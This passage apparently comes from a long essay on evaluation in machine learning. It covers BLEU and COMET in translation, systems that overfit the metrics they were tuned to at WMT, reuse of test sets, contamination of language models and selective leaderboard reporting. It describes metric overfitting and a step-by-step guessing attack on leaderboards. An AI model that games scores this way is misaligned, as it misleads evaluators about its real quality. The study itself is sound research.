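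Some reviewers also pressed authors to rely on BLEU. Marie and colleagues found a 2017 reviewer who was suspicious of a paper that reported another metric, METEOR, "and no BLEU". They say some reviewers even asked authors to remove other metrics. This fits the complaints about dataset X that Dehghani and colleagues described, but a few examples don't show how common such requests were.

The lack of an agreed successor probably mattered more. Kocmi and colleagues pooled the results of WMT's metrics competitions, and among the metrics they compared, BEER agreed best with human judges in 2015, CharacTER in 2016, chrF in 2017 and BEER again in 2018. A researcher who gave up BLEU for the best of these in 2016 would have had to defend a different choice a year later. Letting researchers choose freely also risks what Kocmi and colleagues call "metric-hacking", where authors pick whichever metric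 favours their system. In *Why do we still use 18-year old BLEU?*, Reiter (2020) also points out a vicious circle in which hardly anyone used new metrics because they lacked a long record of validation, and the metrics lacked that record because hardly anyone used them.

BLEU was also good enough for many purposes, and the early alternatives were only slightly better. In 2018 its pooled correlation with human judgment at WMT was 0.955, against 0.959 for chrF. In Microsoft's data, chrF picked the right winner only one percentage point more often. Switching for so little would have been hard to justify. COMET, which led BLEU by almost nine points, was a much better reason to switch, but it arrived only around 2020.

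BLEU usually identifies the better of two translation systems when the difference between them is large. On the pairs where Microsoft's raters had the clearest preferences, it chose correctly 94.6 per cent of the time. Libovický (2021), in *Machine Translation Weekly 85*, uses this to explain why evaluation became more careless. The papers that established neural translation reported such large gains that they didn't need thorough evaluation, and later authors may have copied their style while reporting much smaller gains. The timing fits, since significance testing began its sharp fall in 2016, just after the first large neural gains. BLEU's reliability on large differences also suggests that its faults did limited damage to the field's biggest change of method, because neural translation scored better on BLEU anyway. The losses would be among smaller improvements and approaches that BLEU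 systematically underrated.

Reiter suggests a less flattering explanation in the 2020 essay, which is that researchers may mainly want a scoring function, as in a computer game, so they can publish papers about beating each other by 1 per cent. The first plausible function would then become permanent because established researchers have learned how to score well on it. This could explain why authors ignored even easy improvements, such as adding a second metric or a significance test. Reiter also wondered whether getting researchers to adopt a new metric for an established task was almost impossible, but COMET's spread over the next few years suggests that it was difficult but possible.

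On the whole, researchers found BLEU's faults quickly but were slow to act on them. WMT could not make authors use the metrics that performed best, but it deserves some credit for the eventual change. It compared metrics with human judgments every year, so it had evidence ready when a much better metric appeared.

### ROUGE in summarisation

Text summarisation has a similar standard, ROUGE, which also counts the words and word sequences that a program's output shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE dates from 2003, and Reiter wrote in 2020 that it dominated the field on much weaker evidence than BLEU had. It has lasted at least as well as BLEU. Yang and colleagues found that it was still the dominant automatic metric for summaries between 2020 and 2025, followed by BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meanings. Summarisation has no equivalent of COMET so far. FactCC, which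 checks a summary's facts, was common from 2021 to 2023 but then dropped out of the ten most frequent metrics, while MoverScore and BARTScore became more closely associated with the task. Summarisation researchers ask people to judge the output much more often than translation researchers do, so a bad metric may do less harm there. But between 2024 and 2025 the share of summarisation papers with human evaluation fell, and more authors used language models as judges.

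## What happened when translation systems were tuned to better metrics

By the early 2020s translation researchers had a metric, COMET, whose scores agreed with human ratings much more often than BLEU's did. Developers began tuning their systems to COMET and similar metrics, as they had once tuned to BLEU. The switch provides a rough test of what had gone wrong with BLEU. If the main problem was its crude word matching, readers should notice the gains that the new metrics show. If the problem was tuning to any single metric, the new scores should also diverge from readers' judgments.

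### How a neural metric learns from human ratings

COMET starts with a neural network that has already learned from text in about a hundred languages. The network turns the original sentence, the machine's translation and a human reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a final layer turns those lists into a score. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, write that the 2022 version learned mainly from ratings people had given at WMT between 2017 and 2019. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to bring its scores close to those ratings, typically by minimising

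$$\sum_i \big(M_\theta(x_i,t_i,r_i)-h_i\big)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the original, $t_i$ the translation, $r_i$ the reference, $M_\theta$ the network's score and $h_i$ the human rating. With enough examples, the network can learn that "will not attend" and "would boycott" mean nearly the same thing, which BLEU has no way of recognising.

CometKiwi, a variant of COMET, scores translations without using a reference translation. Google trains MetricX partly on translations in which professionals have marked every error, usually deducting one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

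These metrics also have faults. *XQ-MEval* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows three translations of one English sentence into Chinese and German, each with a single major error. A human expert would deduct the same amount from all three, but COMET scored them 85.6, 86.2 and 94.4.

### Choosing a translation by its score

Developers can use a metric to filter training data or to reward a system during training. They can also use it after training, through *minimum Bayes risk decoding*. The system produces many candidate translations of a sentence, and the metric scores each one as if the others were references. The candidate with the best average wins:

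$$h^*=\arg\max_{h}\ \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}u(h,y)$$

Here $h$ is a candidate translation, $Y$ is the set of translations it is compared with, and $u$ is the metric. The idea is that a strange mistake usually appears in only a few candidates, so a translation that resembles most of the others probably doesn't contain one.

Suppose a German sentence says that a shop closes at nine today, and a system produces three translations. The scores below are invented, and for simplicity each pair gets the same score in both directions. One metric takes off 30 points for a wrong number, and the other takes off none.

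| Candidate | Average, metric that penalises the wrong hour | Average, metric that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The shop shuts at nine today" | (80 + 56) / 2 = 68 | (80 + 86) / 2 = 83 |
| B: "The store closes at nine today" | (80 + 60) / 2 = **70** | (80 + 90) / 2 = 85 |
| C: "The shop closes at six today" | (56 + 60) / 2 = 58 | (86 + 90) / 2 = **88** |

The first metric picks B, which is correct. The second picks C, because C shares "shop" with A and "closes" with B, and the metric doesn't penalize the wrong hour. If developers then evaluate the system with the second metric, they will miss the same errors.

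### Gains on one metric, losses on others

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem *metric interference*, which occurs when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to build and to evaluate a system. Several of them work at Unbabel, which develops COMET. Like BLEURT, COMET is a neural metric trained on human ratings. The researchers had a translation model produce 20 candidates for each sentence of an English–Chinese test set, used different metrics to choose among them, and compared the chosen translations with the model's ordinary output.

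| How the translation was chosen | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 43.2 | 44.5 | 87.2 | 72.9 |
| Highest COMET average | 39.8 | 40.2 | **88.4** | 72.6 |
| Highest BLEURT average | 38.9 | 39.1 | 87.1 | **74.3** |

For English–Chinese, choosing translations by COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point, and the other three scores fell. Choosing by BLEURT did the same for BLEURT. The falls in BLEU and chrF don't prove much, since a good paraphrase also loses points on both. The disagreement between COMET and BLEURT is more informative, but it appeared only in this language direction. In the other three, both neural metrics gave the chosen translations higher scores.

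That agreement may be misleading too, because neural metrics are trained on similar data and can share the same errors. Choosing translations by BLEURT distorted the relation between COMET and chrF almost as much as choosing by COMET did, so a team that tunes to COMET can't get an independent check by reporting BLEURT. Pombal and colleagues therefore also used human ratings from WMT's 2024 competition, and found that COMET scores overstated the quality of a system that had used COMET to choose its translations.

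Language models used as judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2 was used to choose Chinese–English translations, its average rating of the translations rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8. Choosing translations with a second judge, InstructScore, also raised that judge's scores substantially while COMET fell. Both judges are small models by current standards.

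Using a metric to filter training data did less harm. When Pombal and colleagues used a metric to select 80,000 training examples from 10 million, nearly every metric scored the resulting system above one trained on a random selection. Each metric still scored the system trained on its own selection highest.

*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) reports results for tuning to BLEU and to COMET, using each metric to choose among 256 candidate translations per sentence from a small English–German model. Choosing by BLEU raised BLEU by 0.9 points and slightly lowered COMET, CometKiwi and BLEURT. Choosing by COMET raised COMET by 8.0 points, CometKiwi by 4.9, BLEURT by 3.3 and chrF by 0.5, but lowered BLEU by 0.5. Errors shared by the neural metrics may account for part of their gains, but probably not for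 the gain in chrF, which only matches characters. Pombal and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which human raters preferred translations chosen this way to ordinary output. COMET therefore seems to be a much better target than BLEU, though its own score exaggerates the benefit.

Soetedjo and colleagues argue that larger pools of candidates make the overfitting worse, because the search has more chances to find a translation that the metric overrates. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it used 256 candidates throughout and varied only the number of translations each was compared with. Raising that number from 4 to 256 increased the COMET gain from 7.2 to 8.0 points and reduced the BLEU loss from 1.3 to 0.5.

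The argument still plausibly applies to the number of candidates, for the same reason that the luckiest of 100 Letterbox variants looked better than it was. If the metric's errors are random, the largest of 20 errors averages about 1.9 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 256 averages about 2.8. A larger pool also contains better translations, so the chosen translation can improve even as its score overstates the improvement by more.

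### The best score in the wrong language

A more extreme failure occurred during preparations for WMT's 2026 competition, which had no human reference translations for ten language pairs. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make substitutes. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under various prompts, and for each document a program picked the candidate with the best combined rank on MetricX and CometKiwi.

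A language-identification tool then flagged 154 of the winners as in the wrong language, though nine of these were false alarms about Indonesian. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian. The metrics had no information about the intended language, and fluent Ukrainian scored better than weaker Belarusian.

Kanojia and colleagues also checked the metrics against human ratings from 2025. Among the translations that people rated best, the correlation with those ratings was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET (a COMET variant that also marks errors) and 0.07 for CometKiwi. The three metrics' scores had agreed closely across the whole pool of new candidates, but mostly because all three separated broken translations from usable ones. Choosing the best candidate requires distinguishing between good translations, which xCOMET and CometKiwi did poorly.

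A penalty for translations in the wrong language removed all the flagged documents. But human evaluators still scored the final selections up to 17 points out of 100 below the strongest competing systems for language pairs where the program had not chosen the best models' translations.

### WMT25: first by automatic score

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public test of metric-tuned systems so far. The test covered 60 systems. Teams entered 36 of them, and the organisers collected the other 24 from language models and online translation services. People rated translations in 16 language pairs. Most annotators were professional translators or linguists, though some pairs relied on students or a paid online workforce. In 14 pairs, annotators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage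 from 0 to 100.

At WMT25, having people rate every system would have been too expensive, so an automatic ranking determined which ones they rated, usually about 18 per language pair. For most pairs, the ranking combined MetricX, xCOMET, CometKiwi and two language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published the ranking before the human results, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, and warned that it might favour systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations.

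Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in that ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri, but the annotators didn't put it clearly first in any pair. The ranks below include human translations as an entry, and a range means a statistical tie.

| English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Best machine, human score | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
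| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it with rewards from a larger version of xCOMET and from a language-model judge that used the same method as the organisers' judges. In this kind of training, a system produces several translations of a text and is adjusted to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The organisers think this may explain the gap between the rankings. The individual scores for Czech fit that explanation. All three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the annotators and both language-model judges put Gemini ahead, though one judge did so by only a tenth of a point.

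Egyptian Arabic has the largest gap but is weaker evidence of metric overfitting. Many systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and several others also scored below 4. Metrics that don't account for the requested dialect would fail to detect the wrong one even if nobody had tuned to them, so the gap is largely a failure of construct validity.

The tuned system did fairly well elsewhere. It came within four points of the best machine system in eight of the 14 language pairs scored out of 100, and it was the best small open system in ten of the 16 pairs. There was no untuned version to compare it with, so nobody can say how much the tuning helped readers. The tuning clearly didn't ruin the translations, but anyone who trusted the automatic ranking would have wrongly concluded that the system was the best overall.

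Gemini 2.5 Pro held that position, finishing in the top group of machines in 14 of the 16 language pairs. It also had an advantage in computing power because the organisers left its reasoning mode on. Its translations cost them about $251, compared with $32 for GPT-4.1.

Much the same thing had happened a year earlier. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that a system called Unbabel-Tower70B came first in every language pair by automatic score, but not in the human evaluation. The organisers blamed the use of COMET both to choose the system's translations and to rank it. By 2025 eleven teams reported using minimum Bayes risk decoding. The organisers had also added some interference themselves by supplying CometKiwi scores that teams could use to filter the recommended training data.

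Human ratings have problems too. For English–Chinese, the correlation between annotators who rated the same passages was only 0.23, so the narrow differences at the top of that ranking may mean little. A translation researcher who re-checked some of the Serbian results found that annotators had missed obvious errors and had marked some passages as wrong only because they were in the Latin alphabet. But Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT remained near the top.

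### Harder texts

The 2025 organisers also chose harder texts to avoid saturation, and subtitled their findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". They used a model to predict, from the original text alone, how badly machines would translate it. For news, speech and social media, they kept the documents predicted to be hardest and removed garbled ones by hand. English news came only from opinion pieces, which tend to have more complicated sentences. The annotators then rated the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.

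Speech was the hardest category, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes. Fiction got the highest scores, but the organisers had too few stories to select the difficult ones. Even the best system for a language often scored below 90 on a passage.

WMT made its test harder again in 2026. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, describes an expanded version of the 2024 test as mostly solved and the 2026 test as much more difficult. Harder texts address saturation, but they don't stop developers from tuning to the metric.

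### A bias in how WMT tests metrics

Developers tend to tune translation systems to the metrics that agree well with human rankings in WMT's yearly comparison, so any bias in that comparison can end up in the translations.

Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, found that five WMT evaluations favoured adequacy (keeping the meaning) over fluency. They split the error penalties from those evaluations into adequacy and fluency penalties. In 26 to 33 per cent of system pairs, one was better on adequacy and the other on fluency. The overall human ranking matched the adequacy ranking on 96 per cent of pairs and the fluency ranking on 76 per cent.

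Suppose three systems have adequacy penalties of 2, 4 and 6 and fluency penalties of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, for totals of 3.5, 5 and 6.5. A metric that measured only adequacy would rank all three correctly, while one that measured only fluency would reverse the order. Adequacy determines the overall ranking here because the systems differ more on adequacy than on fluency.

Some of this reflects what people care about, since annotators may reasonably penalise wrong meanings more than clumsy sentences. But some of it depends on which systems take part. When Shayegh and colleagues added artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency, agreement between the overall and adequacy rankings fell from 96 to 80 per cent.

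A metric that ranks highest under these conditions will probably favor adequacy, and a developer who tunes to it may get accurate but stiff translations. Shayegh and colleagues warn of this effect but don't test it on tuned systems. The tradeoff might be worthwhile for a medical leaflet but not for a novel.

### WMT26 and language-model judges

By 2026 the trained metrics had lost much of their advantage. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces results from WMT26's metrics competition for eight language pairs. Each figure is the average of two measures of agreement with human ratings, one for passages and one for whole systems.

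| Metric | Kind | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Language-model judge | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Language-model judge | 0.828 |
| chrF | Character matching | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | A version of BLEU | 0.725 |
| xCOMET | Trained on ratings | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi | Trained on ratings, no reference | 0.575 |

Four years after WMT told researchers to stop using BLEU, a version of it ranked above two metrics related to COMET. Developers now tune mostly to neural metrics, so the older word-matching metrics may have regained some value as independent checks. The test set may also explain the result. The eight language pairs included Northern Sámi, for which trained metrics have had little data, and WMT (2026) used references that people had edited from machine output or that programs had generated and selected. Simple metrics had also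 outperformed trained ones on single passages in 2025, which Lavie and colleagues found surprising and couldn't fully explain.

Teams are likely to tune their systems to the judges too. At WMT25, some teams had already used the organisers' judging method as a reward in training. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes an entry that used language-model judges to compare candidate translations in pairs.

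The results in *Hy-MT3* may reflect a judge's bias towards its own model's translations. The paper's main metric averages the scores of two judges, one of which is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That same model, in its reasoning mode, got the highest overall score, two points ahead of the next system. It came fourth with a judge built on an OpenAI model. The differences with that judge were small, and the order could have changed for other reasons, but language models tend to favour the output of their own family.

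For 2026, WMT also stopped using automatic scores to decide which systems people would rate. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that every system would get a human evaluation, and WMT's rules allowed an exception only for obviously bad outliers. Under the old procedure, a good system with poor automatic scores might never have reached the annotators, as probably happened to some of Microsoft's models under BLEU. Human ratings are noisy, but they are hard to tune to because collecting them thousands of times while building a system would be too slow and expensive. This makes them a useful check on the metrics that developers do tune to.

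## Whether repeated use makes a test set unreliable

Many fields keep the same test items for a decade or more. CIFAR-10, for example, has used the same 10,000 test images since its release, whereas WMT collects new texts every year. A test score is a sound estimate of performance on new data only if the method is independent of the test items. Researchers break that condition when they read the latest results before designing their next method, even if they never look at a test image.

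### What the theory allows

Suppose researchers fix $k$ methods in advance and score each on $n$ test items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that one method's score is off by more than $\varepsilon$. The chance that at least one of the $k$ scores is that far off is at most $k$ times as large:

$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than }\varepsilon)\ \le\ 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

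Setting the right-hand side to 5 per cent and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

When 1,000 methods are tested on 10,000 items, the worst error is about two percentage points. A million methods would raise it only to three points, because the error grows roughly as $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$, where $k$ is the number of methods and $n$ is the number of items.

This no longer holds if each method can depend on earlier scores. The worst error can then grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is about 0.3 for the same numbers. With 15,000 methods, roughly one for each paper that reports results on CIFAR-10, it exceeds 1. Accuracy only runs from 0 to 1, so the theory guarantees nothing about that benchmark.

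### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, showed how someone could exploit this without building a model at all. Suppose a competition asks for yes-or-no answers to a list of items and shows each entry's score on a public leaderboard. The attack has three steps:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50 per cent.
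3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

With 4,000 scored items, the score of a random list has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the kept lists average about 50.6 per cent. Each kept list is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given scored item, and a majority vote adds up these small advantages. After 1,000 random submissions, the combined list should score about 61 per cent. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the combined list did no better than chance on 8,000 further items that the leaderboard didn't use.

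The gain grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$, as the theory predicts, but with a multiplier of roughly 0.23. With $n = 10{,}000$ items and $k = 1{,}000$ submissions, this attack would gain about 7 points, compared with about 30 if the multiplier were 1.

Blum and Hardt also suggested why ordinary researchers might do much less damage. The attacker learns something from the exact score of every submission, including the bad ones. A researcher who only checks whether a new method clearly beats the record learns much less about the test items. (The paper's main proposal is a leaderboard that enforces this.)

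### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

A direct way to look for overfitting is to collect new test items the same way as the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for two image benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the original source, and two graduate students labelled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check them as the first team had. They then ran models from a decade of research on both the old and new test sets.

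| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 27 | 27 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

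Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. By one measure, the ImageNet drop equalled about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, except among near-ties such as PNASNet and NASNet.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. If $A_S$ is accuracy on the old test set, $A_{S'}$ accuracy on the new one, and $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ the true accuracies on endless supplies of old-style and new-style images, then

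$$A_S-A_{S'}=(A_S-A_D)+(A_D-A_{D'})+(A_{D'}-A_{S'})$$

The drop in accuracy that Recht and colleagues found on new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images could have come from overfitting to the old test sets, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, or chance. Chance variation was too small to explain the drop. Later models had had more opportunity to overfit, so overfitting should have lowered their scores more, but they lost fewer points than the early ones. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the ImageNet scores returned almost to their original level.

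This argument has two weaknesses. It doesn't rule out overfitting that raised every model's score by the same amount. It also depends on measuring changes in percentage points of accuracy rather than as proportional changes in error rate. The best CIFAR-10 network's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent, while that of the weakest method in the table didn't quite double. The evidence on rankings is stronger because it doesn't depend on this choice of scale.

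### Kaggle competitions

The competition site Kaggle provides a cleaner test, because it splits each test set at random into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but scores on the private part determine the winner. Random splitting should make the two parts equally difficult, so if public scores are systematically higher, overfitting is the likely cause.

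*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average difference was mostly within two points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Five had larger gaps. One of these had improperly split data, and the other four had very little test data in at least one part. One of those four had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people.

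The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, usually amounting to less than one point. This was true even of the largest contests, one of which had 35,000 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggested a minimum of 10,000 test items.

Kaggle competitors know that a private test will decide the prize, so overfitting to the public score could cost them money. Most researchers lack this reason to be careful. An author who overfits to ImageNet faces no second test unless someone builds one years later, as Recht did. But the two studies have different weaknesses and both found little overfitting, which makes the result more convincing.

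### Why the damage was small

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that similarity between models was part of the explanation. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. The models agreed in this sense on 85 per cent of images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if they had made their mistakes independently.

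Similar models tend to be lucky or unlucky together, so trying many of them is less likely to produce an exceptionally lucky score than trying as many unrelated ones. In the Letterbox example, the luckiest of 100 equally good variants gained five points because chance affected each one separately. For two models of average ImageNet accuracy, 85 per cent agreement implies a correlation of about 0.6 between their mistakes. With that correlation, the luckiest Letterbox variant would score about three points above the average. Luck shared by all the variants would change their scores but not their order.

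Even ignoring the similarity between models, the standard calculation, which assumes methods are fixed in advance, allows about 257,000 models to be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images before the risk that any measured accuracy is off by more than one percentage point reaches 5 per cent. Accounting for similarity roughly quadruples that number. Mania and colleagues thought several explanations probably applied together, including the one Blum and Hardt had proposed.

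Researchers often choose a model's settings on the same data they use to report results. RoBERTa's developers, for example, kept the version of their language model that scored best on a validation set and reported that score. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure how much a single round of such tuning inflates scores. In each run they tried 30 random settings, then picked one by its score on separate validation data and another by its score on the test data.

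Choosing settings on the test data raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, choosing without the test data led to the same settings, so there was no gain. On MRPC, a small language test on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points. The best model stayed first on all five benchmarks, and the only changes in order were two swaps between models with nearly equal scores.

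The rankings held because everyone had tuned in the same way. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet tuned on validation data scored 93.61 per cent and a VGG network 93.58. If only the VGG team had tuned on the test data, it would have reported 93.71 and ranked above the ResNet. Fregonara and colleagues tested only one search by one team, using random settings that didn't build on earlier results, so their experiment can't show how much scores inflate as thousands of groups learn from each other's results.

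### Language models that have seen the test

ImageNet-era image classifiers learned from a known set of photographs, so researchers could be fairly sure that the test images weren't among them. Contamination, where test material appears in the training data, is much harder to rule out with language models. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay relies heavily on the stability of ImageNet rankings but warns that this stability may not carry over to language models. A weaker model can outrank a stronger one if its training data included more preparation for the test.

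Researchers can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. GSM1k, for example, is a new counterpart to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. A model that does much worse on the new version may have memorised the old one, but as with the rebuilt ImageNet, the new questions may also be harder.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives more direct evidence. The researchers gave four base models (models trained only to continue text) a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, although none of these were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval, in one case including the misspelling "examble". It also reproduced 85 per cent of the science questions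 in OpenBookQA and 80 per cent of GSM8K.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every question it had reproduced as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first to last of the four models when leaked questions were counted as wrong. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE might have answered many of those questions correctly without having seen them. On OpenBookQA its score fell from 98.6 to 14.2, but only 14.6 per cent of the questions could still earn credit, so it got about 97 per cent of those right. It may be good at such questions, or it may have memorised the remaining ones without writing them out. The recalculation shows that ERNIE's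 first place is unreliable, but not that it is the weakest model.

There are also signs of contamination in models trained further to act as agents. In one task, the agent has to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the instructions didn't mention any. It could perhaps have guessed these from music textbooks, but it stated apparent hidden requirements while solving nine of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so in one.

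The same researchers tested two agents on 89 familiar programming tasks and on versions of those tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8 to 62.5. The changed tasks may simply be harder. The two agents stayed in the same order, as Recht and colleagues had found with image classifiers, but two agents are far too few to establish a pattern.

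### Errors in the answer key

Even a model that has never seen the test can get a misleading score if the official answers are wrong. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) corrected a 2024 benchmark of office tasks for AI agents. It changed the official answer or the wording of 56 tasks (8 per cent), and fixes to the grading brought the share of affected tasks to about 14 per cent. The same GPT-4 model's score rose from 49 to 57 per cent.

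Repeated use doesn't cause errors in the answer key, but they matter more as scores rise. Suppose three answers in a key of 100 are wrong. When the best models score 60 and 70, the errors hardly affect the comparison. Near the top of the scale they can change the ranking, because a model that answers every question correctly scores 97, while one that has memorised the key scores 100. Memorisation becomes more likely the more often a benchmark's answers circulate online.

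### Choosing which score to publish

New questions don't solve the problem if developers can choose which results count. Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, has no fixed test set. Users write their own questions, compare answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they find more helpful, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes. The votes determine each model's score on the Elo scale, which chess players also use.

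*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that means winning about 64 per cent of votes on the Elo scale. Some of this gain could be real if the versions differ in quality. But the researchers also entered several private versions in the real Arena and found that a company could gain an advantage even when its models were identical or nearly identical.

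This is similar to what the Letterbox team did when it reported the best of its 100 variants, except that here only some companies could do it. If every company reports the best of ten tries, all the scores are too high, but the ranking may still be correct. The ranking is biased as well if one company does this while its rivals have one try each.

Developers can produce the same effect in private by trying many prompts on benchmark questions and reporting the best result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the gap between that result and performance on new data a "winner's curse". It also notes that changing the prompt template can change how models rank.

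### Leaderboards with several rankings

Language-model suites usually report scores on several tasks, and a developer can try to lead on any of them. This weakens Blum and Hardt's reassuring argument, which assumed that researchers mostly respond to a single record. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that if users may weight the tasks however they like, the worst case for adaptive reuse returns, and the number of tasks needed for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

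They also attacked saved results from four language-model leaderboards, each with five to ten criteria. Each entry was a program that sent every question to one of two existing models, chosen at random. The attacker then combined the successful programs by majority vote, much as in the guessing attack. One version of the leaderboard showed only new records in the average score, while the other showed an entry's task scores unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on every task and better on one.

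With only the average available, the final program came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49 per cent of trials. With the task scores available, this happened in 95 per cent. The program never came first on fresh questions. Requiring a clear improvement before revealing anything helped much more when only the average was available. On one of the leaderboards, a minimum improvement of half a point left the rate of false wins at 8 per cent for the average and 67 per cent for the task scores.

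These attacks were deliberate and used thousands of submissions, up to 32,768 on three of the leaderboards. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Their results show that the good record of single-score benchmarks such as ImageNet is weak evidence about suites with many scores.

### Which comparisons to trust

Rankings are the most reliable results from a reused test set. A model that leads another by several points will probably stay ahead on new items of the same kind if neither has trained on the test items and both teams have tuned in the same way. To trust a ranking of language models, readers also need evidence about contamination. In the *Benchleaking* results, Hy3-preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both had little leakage, and they kept their order after scores were corrected for it. MiMo-V2.5 was a fraction of a point ahead of Hy3-preview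 before the correction and more than three points behind after it.

Absolute scores are much less reliable. The ImageNet models lost 11 points or more on new photographs, even though researchers had tried hard to match these to the old ones, and overfitting probably wasn't the main reason. A score of 83 per cent on one collection of images is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model will be right on others, and contamination or a faulty answer key can make the estimate worse.

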